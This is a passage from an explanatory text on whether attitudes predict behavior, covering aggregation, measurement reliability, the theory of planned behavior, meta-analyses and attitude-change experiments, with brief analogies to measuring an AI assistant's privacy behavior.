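For Weigel and Newman's study, k = 14, a = .29 and r = .62. Solving for b gives about .16, so the acts were only weakly related to each other. With a and b held at those values, the formula gives these correlations for indexes of different lengths:

| Number of acts in the index | Correlation with the attitude |
|---|---|
| 1 | .29 |
| 2 | .38 |
| 4 | .48 |
| 8 | .56 |
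| 14 | .62 |
| 50 | .69 |

Combining acts helps because the chance influences on each one partly cancel out. One resident misses the litter pickup because she is at work, and another refuses to sign a petition because he dislikes the person collecting signatures. The attitude affects all 14 acts, so its influence accumulates in the total.

The gains shrink as the index grows. With these values, the correlation cannot exceed a/√b, or about .73, however many acts the researcher adds. If the acts were perfectly correlated with each other (b = 1), adding more would not raise the correlation, because each new act would repeat the information in the last one.

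If the measured attitude were the only thing linking the acts, b would equal a², or about .08, and the index of 14 acts would have correlated with the attitude at .75. Since b was about twice as large, the acts must have had something else in common that the questionnaire didn't capture. Some residents may have had more free time, or found it harder to say no to researchers. The questionnaire may also have measured their environmental attitudes imprecisely.

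With 44 people, the result is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval around .62 runs from about .40 to .77. The higher correlation also applies only to the total. The questionnaire still correlates at about .29 with single acts, such as whether a particular resident signs a particular petition.

A value such as security is even more general than an attitude toward the environment, so a values questionnaire should do best at predicting a broad set of acts. Likewise, the assistant's overall score on the developer's privacy questionnaire should predict its total leaks across many kinds of tasks better than it predicts whether the assistant will mention a medical appointment in one email.

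### How unreliable measures lower a correlation

Random error in either measure makes a correlation smaller than it would otherwise be. In classical test theory, the size of this effect, called attenuation, depends on both reliabilities:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behavior measure)

Suppose the true correlation between an attitude and a behavior is .60. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and the behavior measure has a reliability of .50, a researcher should expect to observe a correlation of about .38 (.60 × √.40). Observing the behavior more often might raise that measure's reliability to .90, which would increase the expected correlation to about .51 even though the attitude was no stronger.

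A single act is usually an unreliable measure of a person's general tendency. If we treat Weigel and Newman's 14 acts as interchangeable signs of one tendency, the reliability of their total is k·b / (1 + (k − 1)·b). With b = .16, the reliability is .16 for one act and .73 for all 14. Multiplying the upper limit for the correlation, also .73, by the square root of each reliability gives .29 for one act and .62 for all 14, as before. The aggregation and attenuation formulas therefore describe the same gain.

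That makes Weigel and Newman's result harder to interpret. They may have raised the correlation by measuring a broader range of behavior to match the attitude, in line with the principle, or just by observing behavior more often. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare 14 observations of one act, such as recycling, with one observation each of 14 different acts. If breadth matters, the varied set should correlate more strongly with the general attitude even after the researcher corrects for reliability.

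Unreliability is a much less plausible explanation for the results on the pill. Davidson and Jaccard kept the behavior the same and changed only the question. For random error alone to reduce the correlation from .57 to .08, the question about birth control would have to be about one-fiftieth as reliable as the question about using the pill for two years.

### Is a matched question just a forecast?

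Someone who has already decided to go to St. Mark's next Sunday will probably say that going would be good. The more exactly a question describes an act, the more the answer may reflect a plan to perform it. In that case, finding that specific attitudes predict specific behaviors would show only that people can forecast what they will do.

The objection is partly right, but people don't treat the two questions as the same. A person can think that going to church would be good and still not intend to go. In the studies that Schulze and Wittmann analyzed, attitudes toward an act explained an average of 38% of the variance in intentions to perform it, a correlation of about .62. Measurement error lowers that correlation. If both measures had a reliability of .80, the corrected correlation would be about .77, and attitudes would still leave about 40% of the variance in intentions unexplained.

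Existing habits are a more serious difficulty. Some of the women in Davidson and Jaccard's study were presumably taking the pill when the study began. Those who had no complaints would tend to rate it favorably and keep taking it. Their earlier use could then explain both their answers and their later use. The correlation of .57 would still help predict who will use the pill, but it wouldn't show that changing a woman's attitude would change what she does. Women who started or stopped during the study would provide a better test.

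A questionnaire matched to one act at one time is of little use for anything else, so a researcher interested in 100 acts would need 100 sets of questions. A general questionnaire is shorter, but researchers can use it mainly to predict totals across many acts.

### What the meta-analyses found

The famous correlations of .57 and .62 are well above average. The 88 studies Kraus reviewed averaged .38, and a German meta-analysis by Thomas Eckes and Bernd Six found an average of .39 across 396 studies. Both averages are more than twice Wicker's .15. Eckes and Six also found that correlations varied widely by topic. They were substantial for drug use but only low to moderate for family planning, so Davidson and Jaccard's result is high even for its own field.

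An average over all studies does not test the principle, though, because it mixes matched and unmatched measures. Only eight of Kraus's 88 studies directly compared the two, and in those the mean correlation was .54 when attitude and behavior were equally specific and .13 when they were not. That gap is nearly as large as the one in the pill study, so Kraus's evidence is weak because it comes from few studies, not because the effect is small. Schulze and Wittmann also criticize a meta-analysis by Min-Sun Kim and John Hunter, who sorted 138 studies by how well their measures matched. Such sorting is crude because published articles usually print only a few sample questions.

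Schulze and Wittmann wanted a stricter test, so they obtained the complete questionnaires and raw data of 27 unpublished German diploma theses. The 4,499 respondents had answered questions about topics such as serving in the army, eating health food and moving to East Germany. Three trained students, who did not know the results, rated on a five-point scale how well the measures in each study matched on target, action, context and time.

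Greater compatibility went with stronger relations in all seven comparisons, but none of the effects was statistically significant. In the largest, attitudes explained about 8 percentage points more of the variance in intentions for each additional point of compatibility (p = .06 in a one-sided test, or about .12 in the more usual two-sided test). Schulze and Wittmann called the overall effect of compatibility "somewhat low and disappointing."

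Their study challenges the principle less than that verdict suggests. Only two of the 27 theses reported how attitudes or intentions related to overt behavior, so Schulze and Wittmann left behavior out of the analysis. They instead tested an extension of the original claim, that compatibility strengthens the links among beliefs, attitudes and intentions. All the students who wrote the theses had also followed Ajzen and Fishbein's advice on wording, so there may have been few badly matched measures to compare.

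A simpler comparison in the same data favors the principle. Attitudes toward an act accounted for 38% of the variance in intentions (confidence interval 32% to 44%), while attitudes toward an object, such as credit cards, accounted for 17% (1% to 33%). A rough calculation from the intervals puts the difference at about 2.4 standard errors, which would normally count as significant. Schulze and Wittmann treated it as non-significant because the intervals overlapped, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. The evidence is still modest, because there were only eight studies of attitudes toward objects and the two groups had different subjects.

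Compatibility also leaves much of the variation between studies unexplained. In *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, the mean correlation was .41 for a behavior of average difficulty under average social pressure. Attitudes predicted behavior less well when people felt more pressure or found the behavior harder. This was true of attitudes toward performing a behavior as well as attitudes toward issues and social groups, so asking about the act itself does not remove the effects of pressure and difficulty. A woman may sincerely rate attending St. Mark's next Sunday as "very good" and still stay home because she has no car or her family disapproves.

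## What does the theory of planned behavior add, and how well does it predict?

Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior (TPB) accounts for both things that keep this woman at home. Her family's disapproval is part of the subjective norm, the social pressure a person feels to perform an act or not. Her lack of a car lowers her perceived behavioral control, which is how able she thinks she is to perform the act. These two influences and her attitude toward the act shape her intention, which guides what she does.

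Ajzen and Fishbein had developed most of this theory in the 1970s as the theory of reasoned action, which included attitudes, subjective norms and intentions but not control. They held that an attitude affects behavior only through an intention. In *An investigation into the role of intentions as mediators*, Bagozzi, Baumgartner and Yi (1989) defend this idea for deliberate acts, since people don't always intend to do what they view favorably. They make an exception for acts such as impulse buying, where the shopper responds to a feeling without forming a plan.

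### From beliefs to a prediction

Fishbein and Ajzen traced each attitude to the few beliefs about an act that come to mind at the time. Each belief links the act to an outcome. To calculate an attitude (A), a researcher multiplies how likely the person thinks each outcome is (b) by how good or bad she thinks it would be (e), and adds up the products. The subjective norm (SN) and perceived behavioral control (PBC) have parallel sums:

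A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

SN = n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + …

PBC = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …

n is how strongly a particular person, such as a parent, approves or disapproves of the act, and m is the motivation to comply with that person. For control, c is the likelihood of a circumstance that would help or hinder the act, and p is how much easier or harder that circumstance would make it.

Suppose Ana is thinking about going running three times next week. She rates b, m and c from 1 to 7, and e, n and p from −3 to +3.

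| Component | Ana's belief | Rating from 1 to 7 | Rating from −3 to +3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Running will help me sleep | 6 | +3 | +18 |
| Attitude | It will make my knees sore | 5 | −2 | −10 |
| Attitude | I will meet friends in the park | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Subjective norm | My husband thinks I should run | 5 | +2 | +10 |
| Subjective norm | My mother thinks I should rest my knees | 2 | −3 | −6 |
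| Perceived control | I will have to work late | 6 | −2 | −12 |
| Perceived control | The evenings will be dry | 3 | +2 | +6 |

Her totals are +11 for attitude, +4 for subjective norm and −6 for perceived control. They mean little until a researcher compares them with other people's totals. Suppose that Ana is one standard deviation above the average on attitude, half a standard deviation above it on subjective norm, and one below it on perceived control. Two regression equations then predict her intention (I) and her behavior (B), also in standard deviations from the average:

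I = w₁A + w₂SN + w₃PBC

B = w₄I + w₅PBC

Researchers estimate the weights from data, and Ajzen expected them to differ between behaviors. *Perceived behavioral control moderating effects in the theory of planned behavior* (Hagger, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) reports average weights for health behaviors of about .39 for attitude, .16 for subjective norm and .31 for perceived control. Ana's predicted intention is .39 × 1 + .16 × 0.5 − .31 × 1 = .16, barely above average. The average correlations in Armitage and Conner's *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (2001) imply rough weights for the second equation of .38 for intention and .21 for control. Her predicted behavior is .38 × .16 − .21 × 1 = −.15. Ana has a more favorable view of running than most people, but the equations predict that she will run slightly less than average. If her perceived control were one standard deviation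 above average, her predicted behavior would be about +.51.

The sums have a technical weakness, which French and Hankins called a "muddle" in 2003. The strength of a belief has no natural zero, and the choice of zero can change who has the more favorable attitude. Ben is as sure as Ana that running would help him sleep, and he values better sleep as much (6 × 3). He doubts that running would hurt his knees but would hate it if it did (3 × −3), and he is indifferent to meeting friends (1 × 0). His total is +9, below Ana's +11. If the researcher scores the same likelihood answers from −3 to +3 instead of from 1 to 7, Ana's total becomes +3 and Ben's stays at +9.

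Many researchers avoid the problem by asking people to rate the act directly, from bad to good. Armitage and Conner found that the sums correlated with the direct ratings at .50 for attitudes, .50 for subjective norms and .52 for control. The beliefs on the list therefore account for only about a quarter of the variance in the direct ratings.

### Perceived and actual control

The theory of reasoned action predicted intentions and behavior fairly well. Armitage and Christian (2003), in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, cite a 1988 review in which attitudes and subjective norms together correlated with intentions at .66, and intentions correlated with behavior at .53. But Ajzen conceded that he and Fishbein had designed the theory for acts that a person can perform just by deciding to. Someone who decides to quit smoking, for example, still has to cope with cravings and with colleagues who smoke.

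When Ajzen added control in 1985, he did not give it the role it has in the two equations. Most people are confident that they could shave their heads, but few intend to, so confidence alone is no reason to act. Ajzen instead expected control to be a moderator, a factor that changes how strongly one thing affects another. Someone with no control over an act won't perform it more often if she intends it more strongly. If she has complete control, her intention should be all that matters, and perceived control drops out of the theory. A researcher can test this by adding a product to the second equation:

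B = w₄I + w₅PBC + w₆(I × PBC)

Strictly, actual control should moderate the effect of intention on behavior. Researchers can rarely measure it, so they ask people how much control they think they have, called perceived behavioral control (PBC), and assume the answers are roughly accurate. A smoker who overestimates his willpower may report high control and a strong intention to quit, and still fail. Ajzen acknowledged the difficulty when he told Armitage and Conner in 1999, "When PBC is inaccurate all kinds of possibilities open up."

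Most researchers ignored the product of intention and perceived control and treated control as one more direct influence on behavior, partly because early studies had found mostly direct effects. Armitage and Conner found only 19 proper tests of the product, and nine were significant. In all nine, intentions predicted behavior better when people reported more control.

Hagger and colleagues, including Ajzen, tested the idea on 39 datasets with 13,121 people. The weight of intention in predicting behavior was .42 for people one standard deviation below the average in perceived control, .49 for people at the average and .56 for people one standard deviation above it. Intention predicted behavior better when perceived control was higher, as Ajzen had proposed, but the effect is small. The product of intention and perceived control has a weight of about .07 and adds less than half a percentage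 point to the variance explained.

The average may understate the effect, because most people in these studies reported fairly high control and strong intentions, and the effect of low control is hard to detect when few participants report it. The product's weight was about .10 in studies where scores on both measures varied more widely, and about zero in the others. Hagger and colleagues found no reliable evidence for Ajzen's original proposal that control also strengthens the effects of attitudes and subjective norms on intentions.

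The wording of the control questions matters too. In Armitage and Conner's analysis, people's confidence that they could perform an act correlated with their behavior at .35, while their belief that the act was up to them correlated at .18, though the second figure comes from only six tests. Ana may know that nobody else decides whether she runs and still doubt that she will manage it after a long day at work.

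### How much behavior does the theory explain?

Armitage and Conner combined 185 tests, published by the end of 1997, on behaviors of all kinds. In 2011, Rosemary McEachan and colleagues combined 237 tests on health behaviors, and each test measured behavior after the questionnaire. Hagger and colleagues used 39 datasets from two of their own research programs.

| Meta-analysis | Variance explained in intentions | Variance explained in behavior |
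|---|---|---|
| Armitage and Conner | 39% | 27% |
| McEachan's team, 2011 | 44% | 19% |
| Hagger and colleagues | 45% | 27% |

The theory accounts for people's intentions much better than for their actions, partly because researchers measure intentions on the same questionnaire as attitudes, norms and control, often with similar scales. Random error is unlikely to explain much of the shortfall for behavior, because McEachan's team corrected for it and still got the lowest figure. They found that the theory predicted physical activity (24%) and diet (21%) better than health behaviors overall, and predicted behavior better over short periods than long ones.

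Most of the predictive power comes from intentions, which correlated with behavior at .47 in Armitage and Conner's analysis. Perceived control, the component that distinguishes the theory of planned behavior from its predecessor, added 6 percentage points to the variance explained in intentions but only 2 to the variance explained in behavior. Ajzen would expect perceived control to add more for behaviors that people can't fully control. Armitage and Conner tried to check this by sorting the studies by how voluntary the behavior was. Their raters disagreed on over 20% of the cases, and the groups showed no substantial differences.

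Subjective norms were the weakest predictor of intentions, with a correlation of .34 compared with .49 for attitudes. Poor measurement is part of the reason. Many researchers ask only one question about social pressure, and the average correlation in those studies was .28, compared with .38 in studies that asked several.

The results also depend on how researchers measure behavior. When participants reported their own behavior, intentions and perceived control explained 31% of its variance across 44 tests. When researchers observed the behavior or took it from records, the figure was 20% across 19 tests. In the earlier example of 200 app users, a researcher using the theory would pick out about 78 of the 100 people who say they refused tracking, but only about 72 of the 100 who actually refused. Kraus's average correlation of .38 for attitudes alone corresponds to 14% of the variance. The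 theory therefore still seems to improve on attitudes when researchers observe behavior, though the two figures come from different sets of studies.

A 1988 study of tax evasion shows how much self-reports can mislead. Hessing, Elffers and Weigel found that attitudes and subjective norms correlated with how much evasion people admitted to, but not with the evasion recorded in official documents, even though the team took considerable care to keep the answers anonymous. People who disapprove of evasion may be less willing to admit to it. This gap doesn't appear everywhere, though. Hagger and Hamilton (2025) report in *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* that in their 2015 meta-analysis on the treatment of chronic illness, the theory predicted self-reports and other measures similarly well.

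How researchers word their measures of intention also matters. Attitudes, norms and control explained 54% of the variance in answers to statements such as "I want to do this," but only about a third for "I intend to do this" or "I will do this." Statements about wanting were the weakest predictors of behavior, however. Combined with perceived control, they explained 22% of the variance in behavior, compared with 33% for "I intend to" statements and 29% for "I will" statements. Only three tests used statements about wanting, but the pattern makes sense because people can want to do something without considering whether they will manage it.

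### When the situation leaves little to explain

Reckless and cautious drivers both stop at a red light. Psychologists call a situation strong when it leads nearly everyone to act the same way. In strong situations, as in LaPiere's hotels, behavior varies too little for attitudes to predict it.

The Rasch formula that Kaiser and colleagues used for Campbell's hurdles shows how this works. Suppose that half the employees in an office have an attitude of θ = 1 toward a charity and half have θ = −1. If giving has a difficulty of 0, 73% of the first group and 27% of the second will give, and attitude correlates with giving at .46. Now suppose the boss stands next to the collection box, which lowers the difficulty to −4. Then 99% of the first group and 95% of the second will give, and the correlation falls to .13, although no one's attitude has changed.

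In their meta-analysis *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, David Wallace and colleagues estimated the size of such effects. The correlation between attitudes and behavior was .41 when social pressure and difficulty were average and .30 when both were one standard deviation above average, which lowers the variance explained from 17% to 9%.

In the office example, a person's attitude raises her log-odds of giving by just as much whether or not the boss is watching. The correlation falls when the boss watches only because almost everyone then gives, so the drop doesn't show that pressure makes people care less about their own attitudes. Still, a researcher can't assume that a correlation measured under little pressure will hold under a lot.

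The effect of difficulty is more doubtful. Attitudes should predict very easy and very hard acts less well, because nearly everyone performs the easy ones and hardly anyone performs the hard ones, leaving little variation to predict. *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, an analysis of five surveys on environmental behavior, found an average correlation of .54, with lower values only for extremely easy and extremely difficult acts. Those lower values were probably due to the methods used. Wallace's team had far more studies, but they also differed in topic and method, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of difficulty.

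A developer can create a strong situation by accident. If she instructs her assistant in every test task to copy a customer's full record into the reply, it may leak private details with or without the privacy prompt, and she will learn little about whether the prompt works in ordinary tasks.

### The call to retire the theory

In 2014 the health psychologists Falko Sniehotta, Justin Presseau and Vera Araújo-Soares urged their colleagues to abandon the theory of planned behavior, mainly because they thought parts of it were false. They also pointed out that it explained 19% of the variance in health behavior, and that many people form an intention but don't act on it.

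Ajzen assumed that all other influences on behavior, such as age, income and surroundings, act through the theory's components. A poor neighborhood, for instance, should reduce running by making residents feel less able or less keen to run. Sniehotta and his colleagues replied that age, social and economic status, health and surroundings all predict objectively measured physical activity even when researchers hold the theory's components constant. Hagger and Hamilton cite newer meta-analyses in which some background factors do work through these components. People who understand health information poorly, for example, have less favorable attitudes toward healthy behavior. These findings support the route Ajzen described, but they don't rule out effects that bypass the components.

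Habits are a particularly important route. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, remark that most models of social behavior leave habits out, even though psychology students learn early on how well past behavior predicts future behavior. In the 11 studies that Bagozzi and colleagues reviewed, attitudes directly affected eight of 15 behaviors, over and above intentions. In a study of alcohol and marijuana use, past behavior had larger effects than intentions did. Some of the direct effects of attitudes may be artifacts, because if a single unreliable question misses part of a person's intention, her attitude score can pick up the rest. This explains the alcohol and marijuana results less convincingly, since habit is an obvious alternative.

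More recent evidence also favors adding habits. Hagger and Hamilton describe a meta-analysis in which habits and intentions each predicted health behavior. Habit had larger effects on simple acts and acts that easily become routine. Someone who always buckles her seat belt doesn't need to form an intention each time.

Sniehotta's team also objected that nearly all the support for the theory was correlational. In a 2009 experiment, Sniehotta gave students different messages about using the university's sports facilities. A message about the benefits improved attitudes but not intentions or behavior. One about other people's approval strengthened intentions but not behavior. One about overcoming obstacles increased recorded attendance without changing perceived control or intentions. If the theory were right, the improved attitudes should have strengthened intentions, the stronger intentions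 should have increased attendance, and the increase in attendance that did occur should have come with a change in perceived control.

Ajzen rejected the call in a commentary, *The theory of planned behaviour is alive and well, and not ready to retire* (2014). He had already written in 1991 that he was open to adding predictors that explained a significant share of the variance his own left unexplained. On automatic behavior, he and his co-authors write in the 2022 meta-analysis that people think hard about new or important acts and much less about routine ones. So the theory doesn't require Ana to list the pros and cons of running every evening, but it does require her intention to guide her, and researchers who study habits dispute that it does.

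Other psychologists defended the theory or wanted to expand it, including Mark Conner in his reply, *Extending not retiring the theory of planned behaviour* (2014). He later worked with McEachan, Taylor and colleagues on *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors* (2016), which splits each component of the theory in two. Attitude, for example, is divided into how pleasant and how useful a person finds an act. According to an article in The Psychologist, many interventions failed because of poor use of the theory, which Ajzen designed to predict and explain behavior rather than to change it.

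That defense invites the criticism that no result could count against the theory. Jane Ogden found in 2003 that researchers whose results conflicted with the theory rarely questioned it and usually looked for faults in their own measures. *Theory of planned behaviour cognitions do not predict self report* (2011) gives several possible explanations for the theory's failure to predict physical activity in a trial with people at risk of disease, including the unusual participants, the effects of being in a trial, and a mismatch between the questions and the behavior. Any of these may be correct. But as the article in The Psychologist points out, it is odd for critics to call a theory untestable and also present failed experiments as evidence against it. Sniehotta's experiment is better evidence that the theory can be tested and sometimes fails.

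More correlational studies are unlikely to settle the dispute because earlier behavior could explain both people's answers and what they do later, as with the women who were already taking the pill. Hagger and Hamilton report a meta-analysis of 87 studies that measured people repeatedly and allowed for how stable their answers were over time. The theory's components still predicted later intentions and behavior, which makes it less likely that the correlations merely reflect existing differences between people. But they acknowledge that these data are correlational too. Researchers have to strengthen Ana's intention and count her runs to find out whether a stronger intention makes her run more.

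## When people's attitudes are changed, does their behavior follow?

The studies of hotel owners, cheating students and women on the pill measured attitudes that people already had. Steering is meant to give a model a new value, and the developer wants to know whether the model will act on it. The closest human precedent is an experiment in which researchers change some people's attitudes, leave other people's alone, and compare how the two groups behave.

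In the early 1960s, the psychologist Leon Festinger, best known for his theory of cognitive dissonance, read a colleague's claim that hardly any experiments had tested whether behavior follows when attitudes are changed. He doubted it, since psychologists had published a great deal on how to change opinions. But after a long search with many helpers, he could report only three such experiments in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change* (Festinger, 1964), and he wasn't sure that all of them were relevant.

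Festinger accepted that existing attitudes have some relation to behavior. His example was a 1958 study in which De Fleur and Westie compared 23 students with highly prejudiced attitudes toward Black people and 23 with much less prejudiced ones. Each student could sign a form allowing various uses of a photograph of himself sitting with a Black person, from laboratory experiments to a national publicity campaign. Fourteen of the less prejudiced students agreed to more than the average level of use, compared with five of the more prejudiced ones. The phi coefficient is about .40, although comparing only students with extreme attitudes inflates it. But the study didn't test whether a prejudiced student would have agreed to more after reading a persuasive article against prejudice.

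### Festinger's three studies

In the most informative of the three studies, Maccoby and colleagues interviewed mothers whose only child was between three and twelve months old and asked at what age toilet training should begin. Three weeks later they gave a random half of the mothers a pamphlet arguing for waiting until 24 months. They repeated the question immediately and again about six months later. About a year after the first interview, they asked the mothers when they had actually started.

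By then, 34 mothers in each group had begun training. The table shows how many months later their answers were, on average, than the age they had given in the first interview:

| | Read the pamphlet | Did not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended age, second interview | +2.3 | −0.2 |
| Recommended age, six months later | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Age at which they started | +1.2 | +2.0 |

The pamphlet changed the mothers' opinions about when to start toilet training, but it didn't lead them to start later. The question and the behavior both concerned the starting age, so a mismatch between them can't explain this result.

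Most of the change in opinion had faded among these mothers, though Festinger called it clear and persistent. The gap between the groups shrank from 2.5 months right after the pamphlet to 0.8 months half a year later, so there was little change left to affect the mothers' behavior. The table also leaves out the mothers most likely to have followed the advice. The children were at most about two years old at the last interview, so a mother who waited until 24 months would usually not have started yet.

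Festinger checked for this by comparing how many mothers in each group had started. With the pamphlet, 34 of 45 had, compared with 34 of 47 without it, which again gives no sign of an effect. With so few mothers, though, these figures can't rule out that the pamphlet lowered the share who had started by up to about 15 percentage points.

The second study followed foremen who took a two-week course on treating workers with trust and consideration. At the end of the course they valued consideration more, but at work they behaved much like comparable foremen who had not taken it. Those who had finished most recently were less considerate than the untrained foremen.

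The third was an experiment by Janis and Feshbach on lectures about dental care, with 50 high school students in each group. The most frightening lecture raised the share of students who worried about their teeth and gums from 34% to 76%, while the mildest raised it from 22% to 46%. A week later, 28% of the students who had heard the frightening lecture reported better brushing habits, compared with 50% of those who had heard the mild one and 22% of those who had heard neither. Festinger treated worry as an opinion about the importance of dental care, but admitted that this might not be justified. Worry about decay is also different from an attitude toward brushing in a particular way, and all three lectures persuaded students of the recommended methods equally well.

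Festinger suggested that a changed opinion is unstable unless something in the person's surroundings changes to support it. He imagined a man who enjoys giving speeches until a friend convinces him that they are a waste of time. A questionnaire that evening would detect the change, but the man still has a speech to give the next day, and audiences still thank him afterwards. The experiences that produced his old opinion soon restore it. Festinger had no data for this explanation, but the fading effect of the pamphlet fits it.

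### Experiments that changed intentions

Over the next four decades, researchers ran enough experiments to estimate an average effect. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 of them. Each randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, produced a significantly stronger intention in the treatment group, and then measured behavior.

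Meta-analyses of experiments usually report effects as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The treatments changed intentions by d = .66 and behavior by d = .36. In the earlier example of 200 app users, d = .36 would mean about 59 of the 100 treated users refuse, compared with about 41 of the 100 untreated users.

Behavior was bound to change less than intentions in Webb and Sheeran's results, because intentions are only one influence on behavior. Psychologists nevertheless often cite the drop from .66 to .36 as evidence that changing people's intentions isn't enough. Armitage and Conner's average correlation between intentions and behavior was .47. If that correlation were entirely causal, raising intentions by .66 standard deviations would raise behavior by .31 (.66 × .47), slightly less than the .36 Webb and Sheeran found.

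The agreement may be partly a coincidence, however. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments in which intentions did not change significantly (d = .07). Behavior still changed by .20, so treatments must also work in other ways, perhaps by teaching people how to do something or making them more confident. The main 47 experiments changed intentions by .59 more than these 15 did, and behavior by .16 more, which implies that changing intentions by one standard deviation changes behavior by about .27 standard deviations, not .47. This estimate is rough because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other respects, but it supports a warning in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later review, that a variable's correlation with behavior doesn't indicate how much behavior will change when researchers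 manipulate that variable.

Experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more, with a correlation of .57 across studies. Two narrower meta-analyses found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Rhodes and Dickau combined 11 experiments on physical activity, and McDermott and colleagues combined 25 on physical activity or healthy eating.

| Meta-analysis | Change in intentions (d) | Change in behavior (d) |
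|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | .66 | .36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | .45 | .15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | .64 | .41 |

The reviewers' selection of experiments probably exaggerates the drop. They included a study only if its effect on intentions was statistically significant, and small studies often reach significance because chance has inflated the effect. They did not require a significant effect on behavior. Steinmetz and colleagues, who did not select studies this way, found an average change in intentions of only .34 across 70 interventions.

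Reviews of persuasive messages also show a much smaller drop. A meta-analysis of 702 studies by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that, compared with control conditions, messages tailored to people's motives had effects of r = .21 on attitudes, .19 on intentions and .18 on observed behavior. Across 317 studies, O'Keefe also found effects of similar size on all three. These effects are small, but behavior seems to change almost as much as attitudes do. The same pattern would appear if messages affected attitudes and behavior separately, so it doesn't prove that one change caused the other.

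### Where the effect weakens

Webb and Sheeran found that changed intentions had less effect on behavior when people had little control over the act, as Ajzen's theory predicts, or when they performed it often and in the same surroundings, which allows habits to form. Someone who resolves to stop snacking, for example, may still do it out of habit while watching television each evening. The effects were also smaller after more than about eleven weeks, and for risky behaviors, which people often take up in response to friends or circumstances, without planning to.

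Unlike in the correlational research, the effects in Webb and Sheeran's experiments were typically larger on objective measures of behavior than on self-reports. The treatments therefore did more than lead people to describe their behavior more favorably.

Paschal Sheeran later led a meta-analysis, with much the same selection rule, of experiments that had successfully changed attitudes, norms or self-efficacy (a person's confidence that she can perform an act). According to Conner and Norman, 87 interventions changed attitudes by .47, intentions by .48 and behavior by .38. Another 21 changed norms by .62 and intentions by .49, and 109 changed self-efficacy by .65 and intentions by .51.

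Behavior changed almost as much as attitudes did, a proportionally larger effect than when interventions changed intentions. But Conner and Norman put the average correlation between attitudes and behavior at .30, so a change of .47 in attitudes should by itself change behavior by only about .14. The interventions probably changed other things as well. For example, a leaflet that praises cancer screening may also tell readers where to book an appointment. The larger effect is good news for a health service that wants more people screened, but it is weaker evidence that attitudes were responsible.

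Sheeran's team found that interventions had larger effects on behavior when they aimed to increase a behavior than when they aimed to reduce one. Effects were also larger for occasional acts, such as cancer screening, than for frequent ones, such as eating well. Experiments with better randomization and blinding (keeping people unaware of who was in which group) produced larger effects, so poor methods are unlikely to explain the overall result.

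A few trials have measured attitudes and then behavior. In 2008, Hillhouse and colleagues gave an information booklet to a random half of a group of female students who used indoor tanning. One month later, these students had less favorable attitudes toward tanning than the others, and six months after the booklet they tanned less often. The change in attitudes statistically accounted for the effect on tanning. This result and the order of events are what we'd expect if the booklet worked by changing attitudes. However, the researchers randomized the booklet, not the attitudes, so something else the booklet changed could have affected both attitudes and tanning.

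### When people form a new attitude

Even after a message changes people's attitudes, their old experiences still affect what they do. To avoid this problem, *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) covered only attitudes toward things people had not encountered before. It combined 41 studies with 4,598 participants, who learned about something new, reported their attitudes toward it, and later had a chance to act on them. Many tried unfamiliar puzzles and could then choose which ones to play with. Others read arguments about introducing comprehensive exams at their university and then voted on the proposal in the laboratory.

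The average correlation between attitudes and behavior was .52 (95% confidence interval .49 to .54), well above the .38 that Kraus found across all kinds of attitudes. Participants had not acted toward the object before, so past behavior can't explain the correlation. But the behaviors were usually easy, and researchers measured them immediately after attitudes in 44% of the comparisons and at most about two weeks later in the rest. In Campbell's terms, voting in a laboratory poll a few minutes after reading the arguments is a very low hurdle, and participants didn't have to face friends who disagreed.

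The correlation also depended on how people had formed and reported their attitudes:

| Condition | Correlation when low or absent | Correlation when high or present |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the behavior, not just the object | .44 | .58 |
| One-sided information | .43 | .55 |
| Attitude reported more than once | .48 | .59 |
| Stability over time | .53 | .59 |
| Accessibility | .55 | .59 |
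| Confidence in the attitude | .52 | .59 |
| Direct experience | .52 | .41 |

The first row supports the principle of compatibility for newly formed attitudes and observed behavior. An attitude is accessible when it comes to mind easily, which researchers measure by how fast people answer. The differences for accessibility and confidence were not significant across studies, partly because laboratories measure response times differently. When Glasman and Albarracín compared conditions within the same research report, attitudes predicted behavior better when people answered faster and when they were more confident.

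In the last row, attitudes based on direct experience predicted behavior worse, but Kraus had found that they predict it better. Glasman and Albarracín attributed the reversal to other differences between the studies. People who try something usually learn both good and bad things about it, whereas a persuasive message tends to present one side. Studies of direct experience had also often used puzzles, which mattered little to participants. Once the analysis accounted for such differences, direct experience improved prediction.

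In an experiment with unfamiliar candy bars, attitudes correlated with later behavior at .78 among people with direct experience of the bars. The correlation was .48 among people who had only seen favorable advertising once and .69 among those who had seen it repeatedly. The first two groups had only 25 people each, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

In Glasman and Albarracín's analysis, confidence, one-sided information and information relevant to the act all made attitudes more stable, and stable attitudes predicted behavior better. Kraus had also found that stable attitudes and attitudes held with certainty predicted behavior better, but he mostly had to rely on studies of familiar objects, where past behavior could explain both the certainty and the later acts. That explanation is much less likely in studies of new attitudes.

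Intentions also predict behavior better when they are stable. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intentions correlated with behavior at .60 among people with relatively stable intentions and at .27 among those with less stable ones. A sincere answer predicts later behavior poorly if the person changes her mind in the meantime.

Attitudes based on one-sided information predict behavior well as long as nobody presents the other side, but outside the laboratory someone often does. A mother who has read only the case for late toilet training may soon hear the opposite from her own mother. When people receive both sides, their attitudes predict behavior better if they think hard about the issue. The correlation was .50 among those with strong motivation to do so and below .40 among the rest.

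### Can a questionnaire change behavior by itself?

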